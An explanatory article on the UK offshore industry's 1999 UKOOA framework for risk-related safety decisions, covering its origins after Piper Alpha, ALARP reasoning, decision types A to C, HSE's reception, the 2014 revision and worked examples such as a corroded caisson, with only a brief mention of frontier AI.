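# The UKOOA risk-related decision framework and its application to frontier AI

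## What problem was the UKOOA framework written to solve?

The UKOOA framework is a method for choosing what to base a safety decision on. The UK Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), the trade body for companies running oil and gas installations in British waters, published it in May 1999 as *Industry Guidelines on a Framework for Risk Related Decision Support*. The framework sorts decisions into three types. For a familiar, well-understood decision, an engineer can mostly follow a code. The more novel, uncertain or contested the decision, the more it has to depend on the values of the company and of society.

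People who decide whether to train or release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have to make similar judgments about whether meeting a published standard is enough and how far to trust a numerical estimate of risk with no long accident record behind it. But UKOOA wrote the framework with gas leaks and explosions in mind, for companies under a particular kind of law.

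### From rules to safety cases

Britain at first had little regulation of offshore safety. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the government in 1964 applied 1930s licensing terms for onshore wells at sea and told companies to follow an Institute of Petroleum code. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and thirteen people died. The inquiry called for detailed statutory rules backed by penalties, even though it had found the industry so large and complex that generalisations could be "both inapt and dangerous". Parliament passed the enabling Act in 1971, but regulators did not finish the eleven sets of regulations until 1980. The rules on well control (keeping oil and gas from escaping up the well) came last, four years after the Piper field started producing.

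According to Paterson, the government knew less than the industry from the start and then could not keep up as the technology changed. A committee under Lord Robens, which reported on onshore workplaces in 1972, criticised detailed rules for a different reason. It thought they gave people the impression that safety was the government's job.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform set off a series of fires that destroyed it and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in November 1990, and the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, summarised his findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, but the system they worked under put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety. The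 government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. New regulations would mostly set goals and let operators decide how to meet them, though Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the main recommendation into law. They required each duty holder, the owner or operator legally responsible for controlling a risk, to submit a safety case for every installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough for a stated use. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that the case had to show that the company managed safety adequately and that its measures would reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably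 practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

This duty was heavier than the one on onshore chemical plants. Barrell, who was then running HSE's offshore division, points out in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the onshore rules only required a company to supply certain information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. The regime still stands, and HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* notes that 2015 regulations now govern it in offshore waters.

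### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The legal test at the centre of a safety case is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), well before drilling began in the North Sea. It described placing the risk on one side of a pair of scales and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. An owner could refuse a safety measure only by showing that this burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

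HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* presumes that the duty holder will adopt a safety measure and requires them to show why if they don't, so costs and benefits are not weighed evenly. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most real decisions fall somewhere between these examples, and HSE acknowledges that no simple formula covers them.

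ALARP applies below an upper limit on tolerable risk. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) suggests limits on the annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for any substantial group of workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. An activity that exceeds these limits may not normally continue, whatever its benefits. HSE first proposed the figure for workers in its guidance on nuclear power stations. It regards a risk of about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

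HSE itself says the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), which replaced the 1999 framework, adds that a decision on one issue affects only a small part of an installation's total risk, so the limit on the total will seldom help an engineer choose between options.

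### Codes and numbers

In most ALARP decisions, the duty holder and the inspector compare the measures in place with good practice rather than doing a calculation. Good practice means the recognised measures that competent organisations use to control well-understood hazards. Much of it is written down in codes and standards. HSE decides what qualifies after discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and others. A duty holder who wants to do something different must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. For a new technology, there may be no relevant good practice. HSE then advises duty holders to follow existing practice as far as it applies and to assess any further measures from first principles.

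Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) can inform that weighing by estimating how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. HSE added up the estimates for thirteen installations and got four expected deaths a year before the improvements promised in their safety cases and 1.19 afterwards. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. Cost-benefit analysis then puts a money value on the harm avoided, so that an operator can compare it with the cost of the measure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a figure of £2,264,000 for a death at work, in 2025 prices.

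An invented example shows how the sum works. A platform has 25 years left to run. A blast wall would cost £3 million over that period, and would cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 20 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Leaving aside any discounting of future costs and benefits:

- Deaths prevented: (0.001 − 0.0002) × 20 × 25 = 0.4
- Value of preventing them: 0.4 × £2,264,000 = £905,600
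- Cost divided by value: £3,000,000 ÷ £905,600 ≈ 3.3

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the wall, since it costs more than three times what it saves. Under ALARP, the operator must still build it unless a ratio of 3.3 counts as *gross* disproportion, and HSE has never set a threshold for that. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give only rules of thumb, including a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE instruction to inspectors that has since been withdrawn, used a factor of at least 10 for risks at the tolerability limit, at least 1 or perhaps 2 for risks that were nearly broadly acceptable, and professional judgement in between. So the hypothetical operator could probably refuse the wall on a very safe platform, but would have to build it on one near the tolerability limit.

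The same instruction warned that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If explosions on the invented platform are ten times as likely as the analyst thought, both with and without the wall, the ratio drops to 0.33 and the wall is worth its cost, while if they are ten times less likely, the ratio rises to 33. HSE therefore does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the sole argument in an ALARP decision or to be used to undermine existing good practice.

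### What the law left open

By the mid-1990s, an offshore company had to justify its decisions and had several respectable ways to do so. The law did not specify when following a code was enough, when the justification needed quantitative analysis, or when neither would be enough.

The problem first appeared in the use of quantitative risk assessment (QRA). In 1992 Barrell told the industry to use QRA alongside sound engineering judgement, never as a substitute for it. This gave managers little help when their judgement and the QRA disagreed. In 1995 HSE published the results of interviews that Aberdeen University researchers had held with 78 people at 25 companies. Managers generally found QRA useful for ranking risks and identifying ones they had not known about, but they reported considerable debate about how far to rely on it. Some had found it hard to accept results that contradicted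 their own technical knowledge and experience. Most duty holders had contracted the work out, and many had trouble getting their workforce to understand it. The work HSE listed as still to be done included guidance on how to balance qualitative and quantitative assessment, which industry bodies would write with HSE's advice.

The worry that managers raised most often in those interviews was a drift back to prescriptive regulation, so the answer was more likely to come from guidance the industry wrote for itself than from new regulations.

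Woolfson, of the University of Glasgow's Centre for Regulatory Studies, argued in the mid-1990s that companies had exploited "modern goal-setting" to win a high degree of discretion over safety, and cited confidential correspondence in which UKOOA and government officials drew up lists of regulations to cut. Woolfson also held that rates of death and serious injury had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha. HSE's figures for the thirteen installations do not refute this, because they were forecasts, taken from the companies' own safety cases, of what planned work would achieve. Woolfson was talking about recorded accidents, and suspected the industry of massaging those figures too. Such distrust gave UKOOA a reason to let outsiders see how it decided when following a code is enough.

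Better analysis could not have settled every decision. Shell UK learned this after proposing to dump Brent Spar, a disused installation, at sea. During the company's later public consultation, Wilkinson, a Shell manager responsible for corporate issues and reputation, wrote that good science and technical rigour were essential but not enough, because people's values can dominate their view of a risk, especially when they do not trust whoever is taking it. Participants wanted to know how Shell considered ethics and society's values in its decisions, and compliance with the regulatory process did not seem to satisfy them.

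### How UKOOA made the framework

*The UKOOA Risk Based Decision Framework*, a conference paper by Terry, a consultant involved in the project, gives the fullest account of the framework's origins. It places the project in "an atmosphere of low trust in large organisations". According to Terry, the public and the offshore workforce had moved from "tell me" through "show me" to "involve me", so companies had to make their decisions transparent. Terry cites only two press reports as evidence, one of them from an Aberdeen paper of July 1998, but the diagnosis fits what Shell was hearing about Brent Spar. Terry also thought that the public did not always put information about risk in its proper context, and that safety professionals should supply that context.

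UKOOA wanted to consult widely on how people made such decisions and what they expected of them, build a framework from the best current practice that met the industry's needs, and use the consultation to win broad support for the result. It hired the consultancy AEA Technology, which worked under a technical steering committee whose members joined the workshops and interviews. The consultants heard from HSE, associations of contractors and drilling companies, safety representatives, the Inter-Union Offshore Oil Committee, and UKOOA's own specialist committees. The only organisation Terry lists from another industry is Railtrack, which then owned Britain's railway network.

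The project team introduced the framework at an HSE conference on the future of offshore safety in July 1998. It took further comments from HSE and the unions, with follow-up meetings at HSE in early 1999. The finished document went to the UKOOA Council that February, and Issue 1 appeared in May. In the same month, HSE published a discussion document that was the first draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, its general account of how it makes decisions about risk.

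Terry makes modest claims for the framework. It set out the way many engineers already reasoned, in an order that other people could follow, without prescribing anything different. Terry partly sides with the managers who were sceptical of numbers, calling QRA and cost-benefit analysis general indicators that nobody should apply "in the specific". The paper offers no evidence that the framework led to safer decisions. Terry instead measures its success by how widely it was communicated and adopted, and the project team held a workshop at the end of 1999 to see how companies were using it.

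## How does the 1999 framework decide what a decision should rest on?

The framework fits on a single diagram. The user classifies a decision as type A, B or C, then reads across the diagram at that height to see how much weight to give each of six possible bases for the decision. The 2014 revision and OEUK's *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making, Issue 3.1* have since followed, but the original stayed in use. Bunn (2018) still recommended it in *Guidance on ALARP for Major Hazard Facilities*, for hazardous plants on land as well as at sea.

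### The diagram

The framework's diagram is a wide rectangle with A, B and C marked down the right-hand edge, with A at the top. Lines sloping from upper right to lower left divide the rectangle into six zones, each representing a basis for the decision. From the top left corner to the bottom right, the zones are codes and standards, good practice, engineering judgement, risk-based analysis, company values and societal values. A horizontal line near the top runs mostly through codes and standards, and one near the bottom runs mostly through values. The longer the stretch of line inside a zone, the more that basis should count.

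Beside each letter are the criteria for placing a decision there:

| Type | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing new or unusual; well-understood risks; established practice; no major implications for stakeholders |
| B | Implications over the installation's lifecycle; some trade-offs or transfers of risk; some uncertainty, or some departure from standard or best practice; significant economic implications |
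| C | Very novel or challenging; strong views among stakeholders; significant trade-offs or transfers of risk; large uncertainties; a perceived lowering of safety standards |

A measure transfers risk when it protects some people by endangering others. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of fitting an isolation valve to an oil pipeline on the seabed, which may make the platform safer but puts the divers who install it at risk.

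Bunn defines the six bases, and Terry explains how engineers move from one to the next as ready-made solutions run out:

- Codes and standards are published rules, which may be international, national or a company's own. They contain lessons from past operation, and the engineer simply follows them.
- Good practice takes in the codes and also solutions that have not yet found their way into one.
- Engineering judgement means working out the best solution from scientific principles, for instance by modelling the consequences of an accident. In an unusual situation, engineers often take a known solution apart and keep the pieces that still apply.
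- Risk-based analysis covers QRA, cost-benefit analysis and other methods that use probabilities. The user has to ask whether the results are precise enough for the decision.
- Company values include the firm's commitment to safety, its image and its treatment of employees and neighbours, along with the views of people whom the decision directly affects. Companies do not always write these values down.
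- Societal values are the views and concerns of everyone with a stake, including the public at large. Terry complains that they "change alarmingly" and are often irrational, but thinks engineers ignore them at their peril.

Type A decisions rest mainly on codes and standards, with good practice and engineering judgement making up nearly all the rest. Risk-based analysis has a noticeable role only further down the framework. HSE's *Marine risk assessment* (2002), prepared by the ship-classification society Det Norske Veritas, counts engineering judgement and risk-based analysis together as risk assessment, and finds that it has most influence in type B. It has less influence in type C, yet the report calls for more thorough assessment as novelty, uncertainty and public concern increase. An operator with a type C decision therefore has to do more analysis, even though the operator can expect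 it to have less influence on the decision.

None of the criteria concerns how many people an accident could kill. The marine report places a mooring in the southern North Sea in type A because the equipment and sea conditions are familiar, even though a vessel that broke loose could hit nearby structures and cause significant loss of life. To compensate, the report considers the potential for a major accident separately. The greater that potential, the less a company should depend on rules alone.

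### Who checks and who decides

The left-hand edge of the diagram lists ways to check a decision. For a decision near the top, the engineer consults the latest codes, or uses a formal verification process to show that the design complies with them. Peer review comes next, in which experts inside or outside the company test the judgements behind the design. Benchmarking compares the company's methods and assumptions with those of other firms or industries. Near the bottom, the company consults its own workforce, through surveys or safety representatives, and finally outsiders, who may include anyone the decision affects even indirectly.

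The second scale is seniority. A designer can usually settle a question that only requires applying a code. As the risks or costs grow, the decision should move up the organisation, and senior management should take any decision that depends on values. Terry's reason is that such decisions come out of company policy and affect the company's reputation, and senior managers are responsible for both.

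### Familiar but uncertain

The designers graded uncertainty and familiarity separately when they worked out the three types. Terry calls familiarity "almost the converse" of uncertainty, but long use of a practice does not remove the uncertainty in it, since people may just have got used to it. If the designers had graded familiarity alone, any old habit would have been classed as type A, however little anyone knew about its limits.

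For example, classification societies, which inspect ships and write rules for them, adapted their ship rules for floating production systems. The marine report warns that there may have been too little research or experience to ensure that the adapted rules protect against waves slamming into the hull or washing over the deck. A naval architect could know the rules thoroughly and still not know whether they are adequate for a vessel that has to stay in one place through every storm.

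A decision's type can also change over time. At the values end of the diagram, companies facing similar problems tend to reach different answers. Where they come to agree and the answer lasts, Terry expects it to become good practice and eventually a code. Terry calls this the "living framework" but gives no example. The marine report describes something close to one. After the controversy over Brent Spar, and after another project recycled much of the Viking platform, people would see sending an old structure to landfill as a lowering of standards. The public was coming to expect the next project to match the level of recycling that an earlier one had achieved.

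Marine rules draw on a great deal of accident experience, but nobody recorded which accidents or hazards led to each rule, so engineers now struggle to tell how much a given rule matters on a given installation. A value judgement that became a code would create the same difficulty unless someone had recorded the reasons for it.

### Protecting a platform from explosions

Terry applies the framework to the design of an offshore platform, following the stages by which a gas leak could turn into a disaster. The temporary refuge in the last row is where people shelter while they wait for evacuation.

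| Stage | Measures, with the type of each decision |
|---|---|
| Gas release | Pipework and vessels that follow a code (A); removal of more than 100 valves (A); instruments with no leak paths (A); a single processing train (no type given) |
| Gas accumulation | Rapid gas detection (A); rapid release of pressure from the plant (A); orientation of the platform (A); processes with heavier gases at the platform's edge (A) |
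| Ignition | Early automatic isolation of electrical circuits (A); protection for all external electrical equipment (A); removal of ignition sources from critical areas (A) |
| Explosion | Equipment layout that limits flame acceleration (A); explosion-resilient structures (A/B); equipment strong enough to resist blast (A/B); option of a water deluge when detectors find gas (B) |
| Escalation | Multiple blast walls (B); a protected buffer area (B); a blast wall for the temporary refuge (B); no pipe or cable openings into the refuge (A) |

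Of the nineteen measures, twelve are type A, two are on the border, four are type B and none are type C. All the type B decisions come in the last two stages. Terry does not say why, but a likely reason is that a designer can remove a leaky valve without knowing how big an explosion might be, whereas designing a blast wall requires an estimate of the blast.

Most design decisions are type A because most of them have come up before. Terry expects any design project to involve many decisions about codes, substantially fewer that need numerical analysis and judgement, and fewer still that depend on values. Terry bases this on a "simple review" of issues in earlier platform designs, and the explosion list is the paper's only example. Bunn agrees that codes and standards usually settle most ALARP decisions, but adds that no single code covers a whole offshore installation. Even if each type A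 decision is sound, the company must still show that its collection of standards is adequate as a set.

The diagram therefore adds little to the most common decisions, so the framework's usefulness depends on how much it helps with the harder minority. Oil & Gas UK later conceded that people were unlikely to use the framework for straightforward decisions.

### Two type C decisions

The marine report works through two of these. In one, an operator has cut its crew and improved its evacuation procedures, and now wants to remove some lifeboats. The change involves no new technology, and analysts have plenty of data. The report still puts it in type C, because it involves clear trade-offs of risk and the workforce will see lifeboats being removed. It recommends a QRA alongside consultation with the workers, and says senior managers should address what the workers say. It describes calculation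 alone as inappropriate for an apparent reduction in safeguards.

The other example is a plan to sail a disused structure into Portsmouth harbour, break it up and send the remains to landfill. The report splits this decision in two. The design team can handle the navigation and breaking-up with engineering judgement. The landfill question goes to senior management after discussions with the local community, which will worry about long-term contamination. This seems the most practical way to handle a decision that doesn't fit a single type.

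Sorting decisions into types won't always work, because the criteria are loose. "Some" uncertainty points to type B and "large" uncertainties to type C, with no measure of either. The report finds clear trade-offs of risk in both the lifeboat decision and the choice between a pipeline and shuttle tankers, but puts only the tanker decision in type B. The difference seems to be how people would see the change. Bunn puts developments near urban areas in type B and decisions involving sensitive public risks in type C, so a gas plant on the edge of a town could be either. Terry admits that decisions don't always fall neatly into one type, but offers no tie-breaking rule, such as going by the most demanding criterion.

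*Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry* (2007), a University of Adelaide thesis, found no earlier attempt to classify the industry's decisions and noted that the framework was presented as a "first attempt". The thesis criticises the framework for leaving out decisions further upstream, which is a little unfair because UKOOA was writing about safety. It also describes research that shows what a stronger basis for such a scheme would look like. Nutt (2001) sorted more than 400 strategic decisions into nine types and found that a tactic that worked well for one type failed when managers used it on the wrong type. Terry reports no comparable test of UKOOA's three types.

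### Adjustable weights and conflicting values

A more serious objection is that the weights are only the widths of shapes on a drawing, with no numbers attached. Terry calls them "indicative only", and users may redraw them to suit the situation, the company's culture and the politics of the place where it operates. That makes the framework easy to adopt, but the diagram can't really constrain a company that has already made up its mind. The operator with too many lifeboats could widen the zone for risk-based analysis, narrow the zones for values, let a cost-benefit calculation decide and still say that it had used the framework. The ALARP duty would still limit how far it could go.

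Terry accepts that a consistent process may not produce consistent decisions, because the context differs from case to case. This is reasonable when the circumstances really are different. For example, a pipeline past a school deserves more consultation than the same pipeline across a moor. It is harder to defend when two companies with the same problem reach different decisions only because they drew their zones differently.

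"Societal values" are also difficult to apply, because the people a company consults may want incompatible things. Suppose residents near the landfill site want more of the old structure recycled, but the workers who would dismantle it object to the extra danger. Consultation would reveal the disagreement, but neither Terry nor Bunn gives a rule for resolving it. In practice, the decision moves up the seniority scale to senior managers, who work for the company that pays for the disposal. They hear both sides, look at the alternatives and choose.

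The framework's designers reply that much of the benefit comes before anyone chooses a solution. According to Terry, putting a problem in a form that all the stakeholders share is often a major step towards solving it. When a decision could fit two types, writing down the reasons for choosing one shows how the decision-makers saw the issues. Terry calls this record a key part of using the framework. If the lifeboat operator had chosen type B, the record would show that it thought the workforce would not mind, and a safety representative could ask why. A cost-benefit ratio alone would not show that assumption.

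The reply is good if somebody reads the record in time. Terry intends the checks to cover the context of a decision as well as the solution, but the decision's type determines which checks apply. A designer who wrongly puts a decision in type A will check it against a code and carry on, and the senior managers and outsiders most likely to notice the mistake may never hear of the decision.

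## How did HSE receive the framework, and what did the 2014 revision change?

One outsider, the HSE inspector who assesses an installation's safety case, sees the reasoning behind the installation's most important safety measures. HSE commented on the framework before UKOOA published it and helped to make it better known. HSE could also have told its inspectors to use the framework, but its main instructions on ALARP show no sign that it did.

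### What HSE took up

The clearest sign of HSE's approval is the 2002 marine report, which HSE funded and published. In it, Det Norske Veritas reproduced the framework's diagram and called the framework "a suitable basis" for decisions that involve uncertainty, risk trade-offs or departures from standard practice. But the report carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect HSE's views or policy.

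Part of the framework was already familiar to HSE. In its 1998 guidance on the safety case regulations, quoted in the marine report, HSE told duty holders to rely mainly on qualitative arguments where good practice was clear and to add quantitative ones where it was less clear. This advice roughly matches the top half of UKOOA's diagram, published a year later, but doesn't cover the bottom half, where decisions rest mainly on values.

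HSE's instructions to inspectors don't mention the framework. It is absent from the withdrawn instruction on ALARP decisions, the version which that one replaced, and *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn instruction for onshore sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. HSE's *Fire, explosion and risk assessment*, a web page for the offshore industry, points safety managers and engineers to a 2006 information sheet on risk assessment, whose main text doesn't name the framework either.

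This does not necessarily mean that HSE disapproved of the framework. HSE left duty holders to decide how to demonstrate ALARP, so an operator could use the framework in a safety case. The inspector would then judge the result by a different method. In HSE's onshore guidance, the depth of analysis depends on how high the risk is. For a broadly acceptable risk, an operator may be able to rely on codes and good practice, while a risk near the tolerability limit calls for a full QRA. UKOOA's types depend on how unfamiliar, uncertain or contested a decision is. An inspector could therefore ask for detailed analysis of the North Sea mooring, even though it is a type A decision, if a breakaway was likely enough and could kill enough people.

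### Who weighs society's concerns

HSE and UKOOA also disagreed about how an operator should treat public opinion. HSE distinguishes societal risk, which relates the frequency of an accident to the number of people it affects, from societal concern, which also covers public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Under HSE's instruction, an operator generally counts only societal risk when comparing the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. HSE itself considers the wider concerns when it develops the regulations.

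Under UKOOA's framework, the company considers those concerns in its own decision. Terry lists values, alongside standards, judgement and QRA, among the things that help a company demonstrate that a risk is ALARP. This conflicts with HSE's usual approach, under which the public's dislike of a landfill site would add nothing to that demonstration. There would be no conflict if UKOOA had meant only that a company may choose to do more than the law requires.

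A good argument for HSE's division of labour is that a regulator can consult the whole country and apply one answer to every company, whereas an operator hears mostly from people near its own site and pays for whatever it decides. The task is hard even for a regulator. *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, an HSE research report, calls it "often thankless" because different groups' concerns commonly conflict. When many companies said they wanted to copy the approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE welcomed this only if they recognised that HSE's context differed from theirs.

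The weakness of the arrangement is that if people start to worry about something after the regulations are in force, nobody has weighed that worry and the operator has no duty to. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, the earlier version of the instruction, comes close to saying this. It warns that an accident or a public inquiry can shift societal concern so far that a measure once grossly disproportionate no longer is. Its offshore example is a requirement for each platform to have its own standby vessel, where several had shared one. This suggests that societal concerns do enter an operator's ALARP case, though possibly only after a fatal accident.

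HSE did not follow its own position very strictly. In the earlier version, it says that only societal risk should enter the comparison, but in an annex it calls for "due weight" to be given to societal concern when deciding whether costs are grossly disproportionate. HSE was sometimes cautious even about societal risk. Its general instruction required any measure that societal risk alone made reasonably practicable, but under its onshore guidance inspectors did not enforce measures that only societal risk could justify.

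### Three factors and three techniques

UKOOA's successor, Oil & Gas UK, published the 2014 revision after the framework had been in use for fifteen years. Its writers came from two oil companies, an engineering contractor, the classification society DNV GL and Oil & Gas UK. The acknowledgements list no regulator or union representative, although regulators and unions had both taken part in the 1999 consultation.

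The revision keeps types A, B and C, but groups the criteria under three factors:

| Factor | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Normal business with well-defined good practice | New to the company or area, or infrequent; good practice unclear, or several options meet it | Unproven design or first use; no good practice for the activity as a whole |
| Risk and uncertainty | Well-understood risks; minimal uncertainty | Some uncertainty, but established data and methods can deal with it | Significant uncertainty; unproven data or methods; experts disagree |
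| Stakeholder influence | No interest from partners and little from the media | Some interest from partners; some people may object; possible local coverage | Possible conflict with company values; significant interest from partners; likely opposition from pressure groups and the national media |

Three techniques replace the six original bases. Codes and good practice become a single technique. Engineering judgement and risk-based analysis become another, called "engineering risk assessment". The third is the precautionary approach, which replaces company and societal values as a basis for decisions. Stakeholders' views now help determine a decision's type. If people object strongly, the company has to use a more rigorous or more conservative process.

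This change brings the framework closer to HSE's position, though Oil & Gas UK doesn't give that as the reason. It also limits what stakeholders can achieve. Under the 1999 framework, residents who wanted an old structure recycled could argue that recycling was right. Under the revision, their objection becomes a reason for more caution about safety, which may not be what they wanted.

The revision also drops the 1999 framework's scale of checks and its advice that senior managers should make any decision that depends on values. Under the revision, companies should consider stakeholders' views in complex or uncertain decisions, but risk professionals can run the process if they are competent and consult experts on the installation.

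In the revision, the techniques are cumulative, so a company must meet relevant good practice, or do at least as well by other means, whatever the type of decision. In the original diagram, the influence of codes and good practice faded towards type C. HSE had long treated good practice as the minimum, but its definition covers standards that it has recognised as satisfying the law. Oil & Gas UK chose a broader definition, which covers whatever competent organisations do to manage well-understood hazards. This lets the industry partly set the minimum itself, because, as Oil & Gas UK explains, a consensus can develop "without reference to the regulator".

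Type B decisions also need engineering risk assessment, and type C decisions need it in detail. In the marine report, risk assessment was expected to have much less influence on the final decision in type C than in type B. The revision uses it in type C to inform the precautionary approach. An operator can't sensibly assume the worst about an explosion until someone has worked out how bad it could be.

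The revision also forbids a company to weight conflicting results. Suppose an engineer's model of an explosion shows that a wall will fail, while a QRA finds the risk negligible. The company may not count the QRA as 70 per cent of the answer and leave the wall as it is. It has to re-examine the data and assumptions or question the techniques, and if significant uncertainty remains it must take precautions. Oil & Gas UK notes that this is a change from the 1999 framework, whose weights any user could alter. The new rule largely prevents a manager from getting the preferred answer by giving more weight to whichever analysis supports it.

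The revision also added a rule against what the industry calls reverse ALARP, in which an operator argues against repairing broken safety equipment because, with only a few years of production left, the repair would cost far more than the benefit is worth. The operator once installed the equipment, so repairing it counts as good practice unless the original reason for having it has changed. One worked example allows the removal of parts of a deluge system, which sprays water on fires, from an unmanned platform. The platform was producing more water and less gas than before, some of its equipment was out of use, and analysis showed that those parts of the system no longer had anything flammable to protect.

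Oil & Gas UK classes that decision as type B, even though the workforce and the company's partners took an interest in the removal of part of a key safety system. In 1999, a "perceived lowering of safety standards" pointed to type C. The 2014 revision dropped that criterion, which the marine report used to justify its treatment of the lifeboats.

The 2014 revision has no rule for cases where the criteria disagree. In another example, an operator has to decide whether a new subsea pipeline needs an isolation valve, which would cut off the gas if the pipe broke near the platform. On the table, partners' high interest points to type C, while the variation in North Sea practice points to type B. Oil & Gas UK chooses type B because little oil would escape and the platform already has a similar pipe without a valve. The analysis then shows that fitting the valve is reasonably practicable anyway.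 The choice of type B looks sensible, but it comes from judgement about the case.

### When to take precautions

Under the precautionary approach, a company replaces uncertain analysis with conservative assumptions, so that it becomes more likely to adopt a safety measure. How far it goes depends on how uncertain the assessment is and how much danger seems possible. At the far end is the precautionary principle, under which safety takes precedence over economic considerations. Oil & Gas UK takes over HSE's two conditions for invoking it:

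- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. The reason can be empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis.
- The evidence on consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to carry on with the risk assessment.

HSE's instruction to inspectors words the second condition in a way that is probably easier to satisfy. The information only has to be too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a particular measure with confidence. For the hypothetical blast wall, an analyst could still assess the explosion, so the first wording might not apply. But a tenfold error in the accident frequency could reverse the cost-benefit result, so no one could confidently reject the wall.

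Either way, precaution remains part of the ALARP test. If the best available estimate is unreliable, the company can't show with enough certainty that the risk is ALARP without a measure, even if the measure looks grossly disproportionate on that estimate.

The revision also limits precaution. Companies should consider at least the worst case that could really happen, but should leave out "hypothetical hazards with no evidence that they may occur". This keeps people from stopping a project merely by imagining a disaster. But it may conflict with HSE's first condition, which accepts a plausible causal hypothesis as an alternative to empirical evidence. Suppose an engineer can explain how a new alloy might crack in cold water, but nobody has seen it crack. The explanation would count under HSE's condition. It would count under the revision only if a good explanation is itself evidence, and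 Oil & Gas UK does not address that question.

### The corroded caisson

Only one of the revision's five worked examples is type C. It concerns a gas platform that had been operating for about 20 years. The caissons under the platform, large vertical pipes that run down into the sea, were corroding, and waves could quickly break one whose clamps had failed. Two of the twelve caissons had already failed completely, without doing further harm. Another, which carried water from the platform's drains, hung directly above the gas export pipeline, and the operator had no inspection data for the parts it was most worried about.

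If the caisson fell and broke the pipeline, a cloud of gas would engulf the whole platform, including its burning flare. An isolation valve on the seabed was supposed to cut off the gas so that the cloud would last only about a minute, but the operator had no way to test the valve. If it failed, the cloud would last more than an hour, and the operator assumed that everyone on board would die if the gas caught fire. The platform normally had 76 people on board, but a planned maintenance campaign would bring a floating hotel alongside and raise the total to 300.

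The operator's analysts set a low and a high value for each uncertain input. These are the values for a failed valve:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Caisson failures per year | 0.0083 | 0.056 |
| Chance that the caisson hits the pipeline | 0.17 | 1 |
| Chance that the gas ignites | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Ignited ruptures per year (calculated here)** | **0.00014** | **0.056** |

The low failure rate comes from averaging the two past failures over twelve caissons and 20 years. The high rate counts only the last three years, on the assumption that the caissons were not old enough to fail before then. The 17 per cent chance of a hit came from a standard method for dropped objects, which can enter the water at any angle, whereas this caisson was already in the water and pointing at the pipeline. If every hit ruptures the pipeline, as the analysts expected, multiplying the inputs gives a yearly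 chance of rupture between 1.4 in 10,000 and 5.6 in 100, a 400-fold range.

Workers spent about 40 per cent of their time offshore, so the caisson exposed each worker to a yearly risk of between about 0.6 and 220 in 10,000. The limit is 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000. Oil & Gas UK describes the individual risk as "highly likely to be intolerable", which seems a little strong, because the bottom of the range is well under the limit even after adding the platform's other risks of 3.1 in 10,000.

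Under the revision, a company that treats a risk as tolerable must show that it is below the limit by a margin significantly larger than the uncertainty. The operator therefore did not have to prove that the risk was intolerable, and no operator could show that it was tolerable with a high estimate 22 times the limit. The chance of many deaths at once was also far above the level at which this operator's own rules required a report to senior management, and the operator shut the platform down.

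The operator then worked out that, to restart, it would need to inspect the caisson as far as practicable, fit a restraint to stop it falling, check both frequently, and remove the caisson as soon as it could. With the pipeline depressurised, it could also investigate the valve. It would assume the valve had failed unless it became confident that the flap was closed.

The analysts assumed that the inspection and the restraint each had a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other, so together they would cut the risk a hundredfold. That would bring the high estimate of a worker's risk down to about 2.2 in 10,000, which was low enough for normal operation. But with the floating hotel alongside, the risk of many deaths would still be above the reporting level if the valve had failed, so the operator needed some confidence in the valve before the maintenance campaign could go ahead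 as planned.

The result depends heavily on the two measures being independent, and the example offers no evidence that they are. If the inspectors overestimated the strength of the steel, and the restraint gripped the same steel, one mistake could defeat both measures. With only a tenfold reduction, the high estimate would be 2.2 in 1,000, which is back over the limit.

The example shows that a type C decision need not involve anything new. The caisson was an ordinary steel pipe on an old platform, and the decision was type C because nobody knew the pipe's condition and the consequences could be severe. The revision's table still has no criterion for how many people an accident could kill, so the operator had to judge the severity. The example also does not mention protesters or reporters, and Oil & Gas UK gives no figure for the cost of the shutdown. It is a good test of precaution under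 technical uncertainty, but it does not show how the revision would handle a decision that people dispute because of their values.

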